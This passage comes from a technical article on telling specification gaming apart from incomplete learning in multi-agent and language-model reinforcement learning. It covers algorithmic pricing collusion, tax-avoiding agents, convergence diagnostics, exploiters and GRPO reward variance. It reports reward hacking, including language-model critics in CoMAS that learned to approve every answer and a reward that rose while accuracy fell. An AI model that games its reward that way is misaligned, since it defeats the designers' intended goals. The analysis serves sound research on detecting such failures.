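They also tried to detect gaming without measuring the true reward, by comparing an agent's action probabilities with those of a trusted agent. A score of 50 per cent meant that the detector did no better than chance at ranking a problematic agent above an acceptable one. The best detector for the pandemic task scored 88 per cent, but the best for one of the traffic tasks scored only 57 per cent. These figures are imprecise because each task had only 10 to 23 agents, but no detector worked reliably on every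 task.

Most of these agents were small and trained alone. Larger networks don't always do worse, since true reward did not fall under four of the proxies as the networks grew. However, the approving critics in *CoMAS* show that learning from other agents can create new failures.

### Income that fluctuates on purpose

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a learned strategy as noise. *The AI Economist* (2020) describes a simulated economy in which agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A planner, also a learning agent, sets tax rates at the start of each of ten tax periods. After the tax policy had converged, the most skilled agent's income still varied considerably between periods because the agent had learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which reduced its total tax.

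Alternating between high and low income reduces an agent's tax when higher income is taxed at a lower marginal rate. Suppose the tax is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins in a period and 10 per cent on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in tax. If it earns 200 in one period and nothing in the other, it pays 60. If the two rates are swapped, alternating raises the agent's total tax from 20 coins to 60.

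In *The AI Economist*, a later version of the study, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) report this difference. Their agents moved income between years to reduce their tax, but not under a simplified version of the US federal schedule, in which rates rise with income. This is strong evidence that the fluctuations are strategic, because merely erratic agents would have no reason to become steadier when only the tax schedule changed. The planner's own schedule is only partly regressive, but it taxes income between 160 and 510 coins at a lower rate than income between 39 and 160, which is enough to reward an agent for concentrating its earnings in some years.

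An agent's income can fluctuate without making its return fluctuate. In Zheng and colleagues' model, each reward is the change in the agent's utility, which depends on its total money and total labour so far. Apart from discounting, the rewards add up to the utility at the end of the episode, so the timing of the agent's income makes little difference to its return. An agent whose income rises and falls in the same way in every episode could therefore have highly variable rewards within each episode but almost the same return from one episode to the next.

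Whether this is specification gaming depends on whose objective is used to judge it. The agents are pursuing their own reward as specified, but they defeat part of the purpose of the tax. In the four-agent economy, the planner still achieves a product of equality and productivity 12 per cent higher than a standard formula from tax theory does. In the earlier version, agents gamed the formula's taxes too, so the comparison doesn't show how much tax avoidance reduces this product.

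### Sellers that learn to charge high prices

In markets, the question is whether high prices are a learned strategy or a result of incomplete learning. Murthy and Pandey (2026), in *Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing*, use a market simple enough to calculate by hand. Two sellers with no costs set prices p_1 and p_2, and customers buy from one of them or not at all. The share of customers who buy from seller i is

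q_i = e^((1 − p_i)/μ) / [1 + e^((1 − p_1)/μ) + e^((1 − p_2)/μ)]

and its profit is p_i × q_i. The parameter μ is 0.25, and a smaller value would make customers more sensitive to price. The competitive, or equilibrium, price is 0.473. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is 0.925. The formula gives these profits:

| Seller's price | Rival's price | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
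| 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.223 |
| 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.337 |
| 0.662 | 0.925 | 0.412 |
| 0.473 | 0.925 | 0.368 |
| 0.925 | 0.473 | 0.118 |

If both sellers charge the monopoly price, either can gain about 0.07 in the short run by cutting its price to 0.662. A rival that remembers past prices can deter the cut by punishing it. One later period at the competitive price would cost the price-cutter about 0.11, more than it gained. Economists call high prices collusive when such threats sustain them.

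Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether Q-learning sellers discover such strategies without communicating. They measure the outcome with a profit index:

Δ = (π̄ − π_N)/(π_M − π_N)

where π̄ is the sellers' average profit, π_N is the competitive profit and π_M is the monopoly profit. The index is 0 under perfect competition and 1 under perfect collusion. A run counts as converged when, for 100,000 periods in a row, neither seller's preferred price changes in any situation. This rule examines the policies themselves, not just the profits.

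Checking whether preferences have stopped changing can still miss unfinished learning if the sellers have almost stopped experimenting. For example, if two sellers each have 15 possible prices and remember both prices from the previous period, each seller faces 15 × 15 = 225 situations and must judge 225 × 15 = 3,375 combinations of situation and price. A seller that experiments once in 1,000 periods runs only about 100 experiments in 100,000 periods. Its preferences may stay fixed because it has tested few alternatives.

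Calvano and colleagues therefore test the sellers after training by forcing one to cut its price and then letting both follow their learned policies. The rival responds with lower prices for a limited time, after which both gradually return to high prices. This pattern is consistent with punishment and is much better evidence of collusion than high profits alone. Calvano and colleagues report similar findings when they vary costs, demand, the number of sellers and several forms of uncertainty.

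Learned punishment can also make profits fluctuate after policies have settled. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues study sellers that cannot be sure why the market price has fallen. The sellers learn to start price wars when a rival deviates or when demand is weak. These wars are harsh at first and then fade. An observer might mistake them for unstable learning, but they are part of the learned strategy.

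### Collusion or too little exploration?

Other economists argue that sellers may charge high prices because they haven't learned to compete. Abada and Lambin (2023) simulate independent learners that use batteries to buy electricity and sell it later. The learners quickly reach outcomes that look collusive, but Abada and Lambin show that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. They also show that a regulator may be able to improve outcomes by requiring decentralised learning or by intervening while the algorithms learn.

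A small example shows how too little exploration can keep prices high. Suppose each seller in the market above can charge only 0.473 or 0.925 and remembers only one estimated value for each price. Both sellers tried the low price at the same time, and each recorded a value of 0.223. Both then tried the high price at the same time, and each recorded 0.337. Both now charge the high price, earn 0.337 each in every period and have a profit index of 1 with no variance.

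These sellers don't remember what the other did, so they cannot be punishing each other. Either could earn 0.368 by charging the low price, so each has a positive best-response gap. But if each result moves a seller's estimate a tenth of the way towards the profit just earned, the low price looks better only after 15 trials against a rival charging the high price. Sellers that have almost stopped experimenting may never run that many.

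Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, test the explanation by letting the algorithms explore more thoroughly, which makes them price more competitively. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion*, examine how the Q-learning algorithm arrives at its prices. They conclude that the results are no immediate cause for alarm, although such results have already inspired proposals to change competition law.

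Both sides now accept part of this criticism. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, acknowledge that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design or cannot be an equilibrium. They call this spurious collusion and examine how it depends on the amount and type of exploration. High, steady profits are therefore not enough to establish collusion, and the remaining dispute is about how often the algorithms learn real punishment strategies.

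Neither side's test is decisive on its own. A forced price cut puts the sellers in situations they may rarely have visited in training, so a rival's response could be an accident of poorly learned values rather than a punishment. Repeating the test across many runs and checking that the price cut is unprofitable would make an accident less likely. More exploration can also disrupt real collusion, because a random price cut may set off a price war, so lower prices after more exploration don't prove that the original prices were a mistake. The two tests would be more informative together, because prices that survive thorough exploration, with a response that makes undercutting unprofitable, would be hard to explain as unfinished learning.

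### When sellers change prices at different times

Murthy and Pandey ask whether high prices depend on sellers acting at the same moment. Their sellers use DDPG, which trains one neural network to set a price and another, the critic, to estimate that price's value. In the baseline, both sellers set prices every 0.5 units of time in episodes that last 60 units. In the other conditions, each seller acts at random times, and in most of these it also sees its rival's price only after a delay. In the random-timing conditions below, each seller acts once per unit of time on average. The index here uses average prices instead of profits, so 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Each result comes from five seeds, each trained for 300 episodes.

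| Timing | Average price | Price index |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.785 | 0.69 ± 0.11 |
| Random, no delay | 0.635 | 0.36 ± 0.08 |
| Random, delay of 1 | 0.599 | 0.28 ± 0.09 |
| Random, delay of 2 | 0.609 | 0.30 ± 0.10 |
| Random, delay of 1, temporary fall in demand | 0.625 | 0.34 ± 0.07 |

Random timing cuts the index by 48 per cent, and adding a delay of 1 brings the total reduction to 59 per cent. Sellers with random timing made half as many decisions as those in the baseline, but having less experience to learn from doesn't explain most of the difference. In a further experiment with three seeds, sellers who acted at random times but as often as in the baseline reached an index of only 0.40.

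The effect of delay is less certain. Murthy and Pandey test each condition against the baseline but not against each other, and the rise from 0.28 to 0.30 is far smaller than the spread between seeds. They conclude that longer delays can make the remedy less effective, but when sellers acted twice as often, the index fell steadily to 0.21 as the delay grew.

Even at their lowest, prices under these conditions stay above the competitive level, and imposing delays on a real market would have drawbacks that the study does not measure. The lower prices might also be temporary. Murthy and Pandey acknowledge that, with more than 300 episodes, the sellers might learn to collude despite the delays. In that case, the delays would only have slowed the sellers' learning.

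Murthy and Pandey's price traces reveal more than the final averages, but don't always support their claims. In the baseline, prices rise, then level off by episode 200, which they call the signature of reward and punishment. Sellers that stopped exploring too early could produce the same plateau. A forced price cut would help distinguish the two explanations.

The trace is more useful when demand falls to 40 per cent of its normal level for 10 of the 60 time units. Prices drop and do not recover before the episode ends. This is hard to see from the sellers' reward. It is 7.5 per cent lower than without the shock, but losing 60 per cent of sales for a sixth of the episode would lower it by 10 per cent even if the sellers never changed their prices.

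The study also found a case where high variance correctly indicated a problem. When sellers acted five times per unit of time with a delay of 1, the average index was 1.03, which looks like almost perfect collusion, but the standard deviation was 0.95. Three of the five runs had an index of about 0.35, much like the other conditions with random timing. In the other two, the critic became unstable and prices spiralled upwards.

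For the average to be 1.03, those two runs must have had an index of about 2.05, which corresponds to a price of 1.40. At that price, each seller earns about 0.20, less than the 0.22 it would earn under competition. The profit index would be negative, even though the price index is above the level for perfect collusion. These sellers had learned neither to collude nor to compete, which someone looking only at the average price would have missed.

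### Telling gaming from unfinished learning

The most useful comparison is between the reward and a separate measure of the intended outcome. If the reward is high or rising while the outcome stagnates or gets worse, the agents are probably gaming the objective. If both are still improving, learning is probably unfinished, although the Atari experiment shows that gaming can begin later. Where no separate measure exists, researchers can still learn something by intervening:

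| Intervention | If the agents are gaming the objective | If learning is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Train for longer, with enough exploration | The behaviour persists or becomes more effective | The behaviour changes, often towards a higher reward |
| Close the suspected loophole and retrain | That behaviour disappears | Other signs of poor learning remain |
| Freeze the other agents and look for a better policy | The agent may have little to gain | The agent can often gain substantially |

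The third test is about the agents' own reward, so it cannot show that they behave as the designer wanted. Colluding sellers may have nothing to gain from changing their prices, even though customers pay too much. The memoryless sellers charge the same high price but could gain immediately by cutting it. Profits alone would not distinguish the two groups.

Gaming and unfinished learning can also occur together. In *CoMAS*, the agents were still learning to approve every answer as the reward rose towards 1.0. A researcher who saw only the rising reward would have had good reason to continue training, but more training made the gaming complete.

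## Measuring the policies instead of the rewards

Researchers can't tell from profits alone whether sellers are colluding or have merely stopped experimenting, so they have to look at the policies. In a simulation, they can save each agent's policy at any stage, read its action probabilities and pair it with any opponent.

### A network that looked settled

In *Why Global Performance is a Poor Metric for Verifying Convergence*, Abdallah (2009) simulated 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid. Tasks arrive at the 16 agents in the centre. An agent can put a task in its own queue or pass it to a neighbour, which then has the same choice. The aim is to minimise the average time between a task's arrival and its completion. Agents cannot see one another's queues, and they learn only from how long their tasks take.

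Abdallah compared two learning algorithms, WPL and GIGA-WoLF, over 200,000 time steps. The average service time levelled off quickly with WPL and after about 75,000 steps with GIGA-WoLF, so both systems appeared to have converged. Abdallah then calculated each agent's policy entropy:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log₂ π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of action a. An agent that chooses evenly among four neighbours has an entropy of 2 bits. If it chooses one of them 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent, its entropy is 0.24 bits.

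Under WPL, the average entropy of the 100 agents' policies had levelled off. Under GIGA-WoLF, it was still falling at the end, so the agents were still narrowing their choices. Abdallah ran the simulation again for 600,000 steps. After about 250,000 steps, the service time under GIGA-WoLF slowly worsened while entropy kept falling. Under WPL, service time and entropy both stayed level.

Service time had been flat for about 125,000 steps when the first simulation ended, so even a long plateau did not guarantee stability. Abdallah points out that no theory establishes how long a plateau must last. The study covers a single case, reports no repeat runs, and does not identify the cause of the decline. The cause may be that agents that send nearly all their work to one neighbour can no longer spread the load.

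### What entropy and update divergence can miss

Falling entropy proves that policies are changing, but they may still be changing when entropy is steady. A player who switches from 90 per cent heads to 90 per cent tails has an entropy of 0.47 bits before and after. Averaging entropy over agents can hide even more change. In matching pennies, players that circle the equilibrium can each swing between 90 and 10 per cent heads indefinitely, while their average entropy stays between 0.69 and 0.73 bits.

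Policies can still have high entropy after learning has finished. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player's policy has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. The target-acquisition study of four reward designs concluded that robots trained with one design had not converged, because their policies' entropy stayed high. That conclusion is sound only if the task requires the robots to favour particular actions.

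Update divergence measures the change itself. Khlifi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*, calculate it for each agent as

D(π‖π′) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π′(a)]

where π is the current policy and π′ is the previous one. It is zero if the update changed nothing, even for an agent that acts at random. The switch from 90 per cent heads to 90 per cent tails gives 1.76 if it happens in one update.

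Update divergence can stay small while a policy slowly changes a lot. Suppose a player moves from 50 to 90 per cent heads in 1,000 equal steps. Each step has a divergence of less than 0.000001, and the steps sum to about 0.0004. The divergence between the first policy and the last is 0.37, roughly 800 times that sum. Lowering the learning rate also reduces update divergence, whether or not the agents have anything left to learn.

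Comparing policies from points further apart in training partly solves the problem. *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2019) counts an agent as converged only if, throughout the last fifth of play, none of its action probabilities moves more than 0.05 from its value at the start of that period. The drifting player would fail this test because its probability of heads rises by 0.08 in that period. But an agent near the turning point of a very slow cycle could still pass.

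### When the better agents keep changing

*Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms* also notes that a higher rate of convergence is not always better. Khlifi and colleagues found an example in the foraging game, where robots must combine their skill levels to collect items. They trained several algorithms, including MAA2C and MAPPO, on seven versions of the game with ten seeds each. These two are closely related, but MAPPO also clips its updates to keep the policy from changing too much at once. The probability that MAA2C did better than MAPPO was close to 1.

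To find out why, Khlifi and colleagues examined entropy and update divergence in one version, with three agents and five items on a 15-by-15 grid. The MAA2C agents changed slowly at first and then substantially. They became more certain of their actions, but their policies never fully converged. The MAPPO agents seemed to get stuck early in training and stayed stuck for over a million steps. MAPPO was the worse algorithm even though its agents had steadier policies.

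The performance gap was measured over ten seeds, but the stability plots come from only one, and that run may have been unusually bad for MAPPO. Khlifi and colleagues suggest that clipping trapped the MAPPO agents in a poor policy, but they did not test this by varying the amount of clipping.

They also measure how often each agent uses each action during evaluation. If n_a is the number of times an agent chose action a, its score is

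exp(n_a) / Σ exp(n_b)

where the sum runs over all its actions. On this measure, one movement action dominated among the MAPPO agents. However, the exponential greatly exaggerates differences between counts. An agent that moved left 30 times and right 25 times would score 99.3 per cent for left and 0.7 per cent for right, although the actual shares are 55 and 45 per cent. The apparent dominance might therefore reflect a small difference in behaviour, and simple percentages would be easier to interpret.

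### Training as a noisy dynamical system

Measures of change do not show what kind of path the policies follow. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study that path by treating the whole training process as a coupled stochastic dynamical system. In simplified form, two agents with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ follow

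θ₁(h + 1) = g₁(θ₁(h), θ₂(h)) + noise

θ₂(h + 1) = g₂(θ₁(h), θ₂(h)) + noise

where h counts updates and g₁ and g₂ combine the learning rules with the game. The equations are coupled because each agent's update depends on what the other does. Noise comes from exploration, chance events in the environment and the random choice of training data.

Because of the noise, parameters may never stop moving completely. They may hover around a fixed point. They may also go round a noise-driven cycle, or quasi-cycle, in which random disturbances sustain oscillations that would otherwise die out. In a chaotic system, paths that start close together move apart exponentially. The study uses four tests to identify these patterns after discarding the early part of training:

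- The spread of the parameters is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in their covariance matrix. A low value indicates a fixed point.
- The Lyapunov exponent λ is the rate at which nearby paths separate. If their distance changes from d₀ to d_h over h updates, λ is about (1/h) ln(d_h/d₀). A negative value indicates a noisy fixed point, a value near zero a cycle or neutral stability, and a positive value chaos.
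- The correlation dimension D₂ describes the shape that the path traces. The share of pairs of points closer together than a small distance r grows in proportion to r^D₂. D₂ is about 0 for a fixed point and 1 for a cycle, while a fractional value above 1 suggests chaos.
- A recurrence plot has time on both axes and marks every pair of times at which the parameters were nearly the same. Regularly spaced diagonal lines indicate a cycle, and scattered points indicate noise or chaos.

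Rudd-Jones and colleagues applied these tests to agents that each used deep Q-learning, with eight seeds per game. The games included Chicken, a version of the hawk-dove game, and Simple Spread, in which three agents must cover different landmarks without colliding.

| Game | Spread | λ | D₂ | Interpretation in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.102 | About 0 | 0.438 | Fixed point |
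| Matching pennies | 2.351 | 0.039 | 1.154 | Cycle |
| Stag hunt | 0.553 | About 0 | 0.628 | None given |
| Chicken | 0.118 | About 0 | 0.760 | None given |
| Simple Spread | 0.956 | About 0 | 0.441 | Noise-driven cycle |

Matching pennies clearly differs from the prisoner's dilemma, but the other distinctions are less certain. The prisoner's dilemma and Simple Spread have almost the same D₂ and λ, yet the study calls one a fixed point and the other a noise-driven cycle. Their numbers differ mainly in the spread, which also depends on the number and scale of the parameters. In matching pennies, a positive λ and a fractional D₂ above 1 would indicate chaos by the study's own criteria. But the recurrence plot supports the study's interpretation of a cycle, and noise may have raised the estimate of λ by pushing neighbouring points apart. Researchers therefore can't diagnose a system by comparing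 these numbers with fixed cut-offs.

The results also depended on the algorithm. With small learning rates, ordinary Q-learning and a policy-gradient method roughly followed the paths that replicator dynamics predicts in the four simpler games. Deep Q-learning produced widening cycles in matching pennies and drifted towards defection in Chicken. So at least one kind of deep learner can cycle much as the theory of small games suggests, although others may not.

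Movement in parameters can also wrongly suggest that agents are still changing their behaviour, because two neural networks with different weights may choose exactly the same actions. Recording the action probabilities in a fixed set of situations would avoid this problem. Rudd-Jones and colleagues add that their estimates may depend on how much early training they discard and, in larger systems, on how they compress many parameters into a few.

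Further trials on matching pennies varied how often agents still explored at the end of training. A small amount of exploration produced cycles, but without exploration the parameters converged to a fixed point. That fixed point can't be an equilibrium. A Q-learner that never explores always picks the action with the higher estimated value, so unless its estimates are exactly tied, it makes the same choice every round. One of the two players then loses every round and could win by switching. All four tests could show perfect convergence in a case like this.

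### How much an agent could gain

The best-response gap detects this failure. For agent i it is

gap_i = max u_i(π′_i, π_−i) − u_i(π_i, π_−i)

where u_i is the agent's expected return, π_−i are the other agents' policies, and the maximum is over every policy π′_i that agent i could use instead. If both players in matching pennies always choose heads, the gap is 0 for the matcher, who already wins, and 1 − (−1) = 2 for the mismatcher.

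Researchers combine the agents' gaps in different ways. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses their average, which would be 1 here. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses their sum, which would be 2. Both measures are zero only at equilibrium, but values from different studies may need rescaling before comparison.

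In *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sidahmed and Chavdarova (2024) trained deep learners on rock-paper-scissors and measured the squared distance between the learned probabilities and the known equilibrium of one third each. Agents trained in the standard way came to repeat a few actions and tie with each other, so their rewards levelled off even though a better opponent could have beaten them. Agents trained with a method that periodically averages each network with an earlier copy learned to randomise almost evenly, but their rewards never levelled off. On average over ten seeds, the standard agents eventually moved away from equilibrium, while the others stayed close to it. Judging convergence by steady rewards would therefore have ranked the two methods the wrong way round.

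In most games, nobody knows the equilibrium in advance, but a computer can sometimes calculate the gap exactly. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) presents software that calculates it for five games with hidden information, including forms of liar's dice, noughts and crosses, and the board game Hex. Each game has millions of situations a player could face, but the calculation takes only about 30 to 90 seconds. The paper uses the software to compare seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs.

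One of the algorithms, PSRO, builds a collection of policies by repeatedly training a best response to a mixture of the earlier ones. In one version of Hex, it reached equilibrium with some seeds but not others under the same settings. Early experiments also suggested that every algorithm kept reducing its gap after 10 million steps, when Rudolph and colleagues compared them. Most runs had therefore probably not reached equilibrium by then, and average rewards in a zero-sum game might not have shown this.

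### Training an exploiter

Larger games rule out an exact calculation. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so researchers estimate the gap by training a new agent to exploit the old ones. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) describes the procedure for simulated electricity markets:

1. Freeze the policies of all agents except one.
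2. Train a new policy for that agent to maximise its own return, preferably from several random starting points.
3. Evaluate the new policies and keep the best.
4. Subtract the return of the agent's original policy, then repeat the process for each of the other agents.

The other agents have stopped learning, so the environment is stationary and an ordinary single-agent algorithm can train the exploiter. But a weak exploiter earns less than the best possible one would, so the estimate is a lower bound on the gap, apart from errors in measuring the returns.

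Timbers and colleagues tested how large the shortfall can be. They used simple poker strategies whose weaknesses can be calculated exactly, and compared a learned exploiter with an older method that doesn't search far ahead and relies on a rule of thumb about poker. The figures are in big blinds (a standard betting unit) per game.

| Frozen strategy | Exact value | Learned exploiter | Poker search |
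|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The learned exploiter found 69 per cent of the possible gain against a player who always calls, and the search found 65 per cent against a random player. Each did badly against the other's opponent, so using several kinds of exploiter is safer than relying on one. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three kinds and keeps the highest result.

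Exploiters can also fail completely. Timbers and colleagues trained one against their own version of the chess program AlphaZero. It learned to exploit an early copy, saved after 50,000 training updates, but not copies saved after 100,000 or more. The later copies were probably still beatable, because the final program could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, another chess program. Timbers and colleagues believe the exploiter never won a game against the later copies and so had no successes to learn from.

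An estimated gap tracked over time can fall faster than the true gap if every version of the agent faces an exploiter with the same training budget, because stronger opponents are harder to learn to exploit. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), an exploiter's average reward against a program that plays Liar's Poker fell to about 0.25 units per round for more advanced versions. The program had probably improved, but the fall may overstate by how much.

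*NashDreamer* (2026) includes a check for exploiters that were trained too briefly. An exploiter could always match the agent it replaces by copying its policy, so the true gap can't be negative. If the exploiter earns less than the original agent did, its training was too short. Passing the check doesn't mean the training was long enough, since an exploiter that only matches the original agent gives an estimated gap of zero even if a better policy exists.

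*NashDreamer* also trains ten exploiters and keeps the highest score, which tightens the lower bound. However, the highest of several noisy scores can be too high. Suppose ten exploiters each play 1,000 rounds of matching pennies against an opponent at equilibrium. None can gain anything in expectation, but each exploiter's average score has a standard error of 0.032, so the best of the ten will be about 0.05 above zero on average. Evaluating the winner again in new rounds removes this error.

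A large gap doesn't always mean that an agent is weak. Timbers and colleagues trained a version of AlphaZero for Go that beat two established Go programs in every game, but their exploiter learned to beat it almost every time. The exploiter steered games towards positions where AlphaZero misjudged how the computer would count the stones at the end. AlphaZero would have won under human scoring conventions. It was far from equilibrium under the computer's rules, but that might not matter to someone who wanted a strong opponent for human players.

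A gap of zero doesn't mean that the agents do well, either. In the stag hunt, the gap is zero even when both hunters choose hare, though both would do better hunting stag together.

### Pairing agents from different runs

Agents can be at equilibrium with their own partners and still fail with anyone else's. Cross-play tests for this by pairing agents from separate training runs. Let J(a, b) be the team's return when the first agent comes from run a and the second from run b. With n runs, the two averages to compare are

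own partners: (1/n) Σ J(a, a)

other partners: [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ J(a, b), over all pairs with a ≠ b

Suppose two cars that meet on a narrow road each receive a reward of 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. In five training runs the cars learn to keep left, and in five others they learn to keep right. Every run has a return of 1, so the variance is zero both within and across runs. No policy is changing, and no agent could gain by switching alone. But when cars from different runs are paired, only 40 of the 90 possible pairings succeed, so the average return falls to 0.44.

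Low scores in cross-play show that the runs have learned incompatible conventions, not that they are unconverged. More training would not help the cars, because each already plays the best response to its own partner. High scores can be misleading too. If a quirk in the software made all ten runs keep left, cross-play would be perfect, but the cars would still crash into a new car that kept right.

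In competitive games, swapping opponents can show which side has improved. Sidahmed and Chavdarova trained predators and prey with the standard method and with their averaging method, then tested all four combinations over five seeds. (The caption to their results names a different game.) The predators' average rewards were:

| | Standard prey | Prey trained with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard predators** | 2.99 | 2.14 |
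| **Predators trained with averaging** | 7.41 | 5.44 |

Against the prey they trained with, the predators trained with averaging earned 5.44 and the standard predators earned 2.99. The difference could come from better predators or worse prey. The other two combinations show that the predators were better, because they earned much more than the standard predators against the same prey. The evidence that averaging also improved the prey is weaker. Standard predators earned 0.85 less against prey trained with averaging, which is about the standard error with five seeds.

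Success against a few opponents doesn't show how exploitable an agent is. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent on Leduc, a simplified form of poker, and played it against a near-equilibrium strategy. That strategy won only about 30 per cent of what a perfect exploiter could have won. Calculated exactly, the trained agent's exploitability was slightly higher than that of an agent acting at random (4.78 against 4.74). Rudolph and colleagues also warn that head-to-head results can be cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors.

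### Rigid driving behind converged rewards

If a reliable solution to the task exists, researchers can compare the agents' policies with it directly. Han, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *Policy Optimality Measurement for Multi-Vehicle Decision-Making*, do this for automated cars that share a 250-metre stretch of four-lane road with human drivers. A slow but thorough tree search estimates the value Q(s, a) of every combination of actions a in a traffic situation s. These values define a reference policy:

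π_ref(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/κ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/κ)

where the sum runs over all combinations b. A higher temperature κ makes the reference more even-handed between good and bad actions. The learned policy π then receives the score

M = exp(−Σ π_ref(a | s) ln[π_ref(a | s)/π(a | s)])

which is 1 if the policies are identical and approaches 0 if the learned policy almost never takes an action that the reference favours. For example, if the reference yields half the time and accelerates half the time, but the learned policy yields only 1 per cent of the time, the score is 0.20.

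Han and colleagues trained all their systems to convergence with the same reward function for the driving task. One system, RepNet-QMIX, had a policy that hardly responded to traffic. Its cars favoured two actions, maintaining speed and accelerating, while the reference switched actions as the situation changed. An individual car's choice matched the reference 33.94 per cent of the time. The score for the whole group varied between 0.25 and 0.96, probably because favouring the same two actions suits only some situations.

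Checking whether the policies were still changing would not have caught this problem, because a policy can settle during training and still ignore what is happening on the road. Han and colleagues argue that converged rewards hid the rigidity, but they don't show the reward curves, so it is unclear how steady the rewards were. With their exploration method, TPE, individual matches rose to 69.49 per cent and the group score stayed above 0.91. They don't report the number of seeds, and TPE's advantage needs independent confirmation.

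A policy can also score well but rarely match the reference's top action. Even with TPE, the group's combined action matched the reference only 15.73 per cent of the time. This may not be a serious failure, since several combinations may be almost equally good. If the reference gives two actions probabilities of 51 and 49 per cent and the learned policy reverses them, their top choices never match, but the score is above 0.999. Another weakness is that the score depends on κ. At a very high temperature, the reference is nearly random, and an untrained policy could score close to 1.

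TPE adds a bonus to the driving reward when cars coordinate in predictable ways. When the weight on this bonus rose from 0 to 0.02, average scores increased from 0.65 to 0.93 for steering and from 0.70 to 0.84 for speed control. At weights of 0.2 or more, the speed control score fell sharply. According to Han and colleagues, the cars had learned to slow down and stand still, which made them predictable but blocked traffic. The comparison could reveal this because the tree search optimized only the driving reward. If that reward had also contained a loophole, the search might have exploited it, and cars that did the same could have scored close to 1.

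## Language-model agents: when too little variance is the warning

In most of the systems described so far, researchers become suspicious when rewards vary widely. Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning often worry instead when rewards vary too little, because a popular family of algorithms learns by comparing several attempts at the same task. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

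### Learning from differences within a group

One of these algorithms, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model attempt a task several times and scores each attempt against the others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, give the formula for this score, the group-relative advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R_i is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the attempts in the group. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in that attempt, and a negative one makes it less likely.

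Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a pass-or-fail task and two of them pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Dividing each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives each pass an advantage of 1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.58. If all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every difference is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, but programs usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, so all eight advantages are 0. The same happens if all eight fail. A group without variance therefore provides no learning signal, although other parts of the training objective may still change the model.

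This is within-run variance for a single policy on a single task. Differences between easy and hard tasks don't contribute to it.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a tiny difference in reward into a large advantage. If seven attempts score 0.50 and the eighth scores 0.51, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had passed and the other seven had failed. The model learns just as strongly from the 0.01 difference, even if it was due to chance.

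### Mastery and failure can look the same

If each attempt passes independently with probability p, the chance that all n attempts in a group agree is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate | Groups without variance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% |

A model that almost always fails has as many groups without variance as one that almost always succeeds. Average reward distinguishes the two. At 0.95 the model has nearly mastered the tasks, while at 0.05 it has little to learn from and may have stalled. The share of groups without variance also falls as groups get larger. At a success rate of 95 per cent, it is 66 per cent with eight attempts per group and 44 per cent with sixteen.

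Average reward is less helpful when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half. Its average reward is 0.5. According to the table, almost every group should have some variance at that average, but here none do, and learning has stopped. The standard deviation over all rewards is also 0.5, the highest possible for pass-or-fail rewards, so a chart of the overall spread would not show the problem. Counting the all-pass and all-fail groups separately would.

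*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide based on training runs with one or a few graphics processors, recommends checking group variance early when reward is stuck at 0. It also recommends checking the reward for correct formatting and the code that extracts the model's answer. Those checks are essential because when the average pass-or-fail reward is exactly 0, every group has zero variance, whether the tasks are too hard or the grader can't parse the answers. If the average is 1 per cent, about 8 per cent of groups of eight contain a success, and the model can learn from those groups.

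A high average reward can also be misleading. Verma mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In *CoMAS*, the language-model critics that learned to approve every answer would also produce groups with high rewards and no variance.

### The Echo Trap

Wang and colleagues studied what happens when variance disappears during training. They trained small language models on four tasks:

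- In Bandit, the model chooses between two options whose names hint at how risky they are.
- In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back.
- In Frozen Lake, it crosses slippery ice.
- In WebShop, it searches for a product and buys it.

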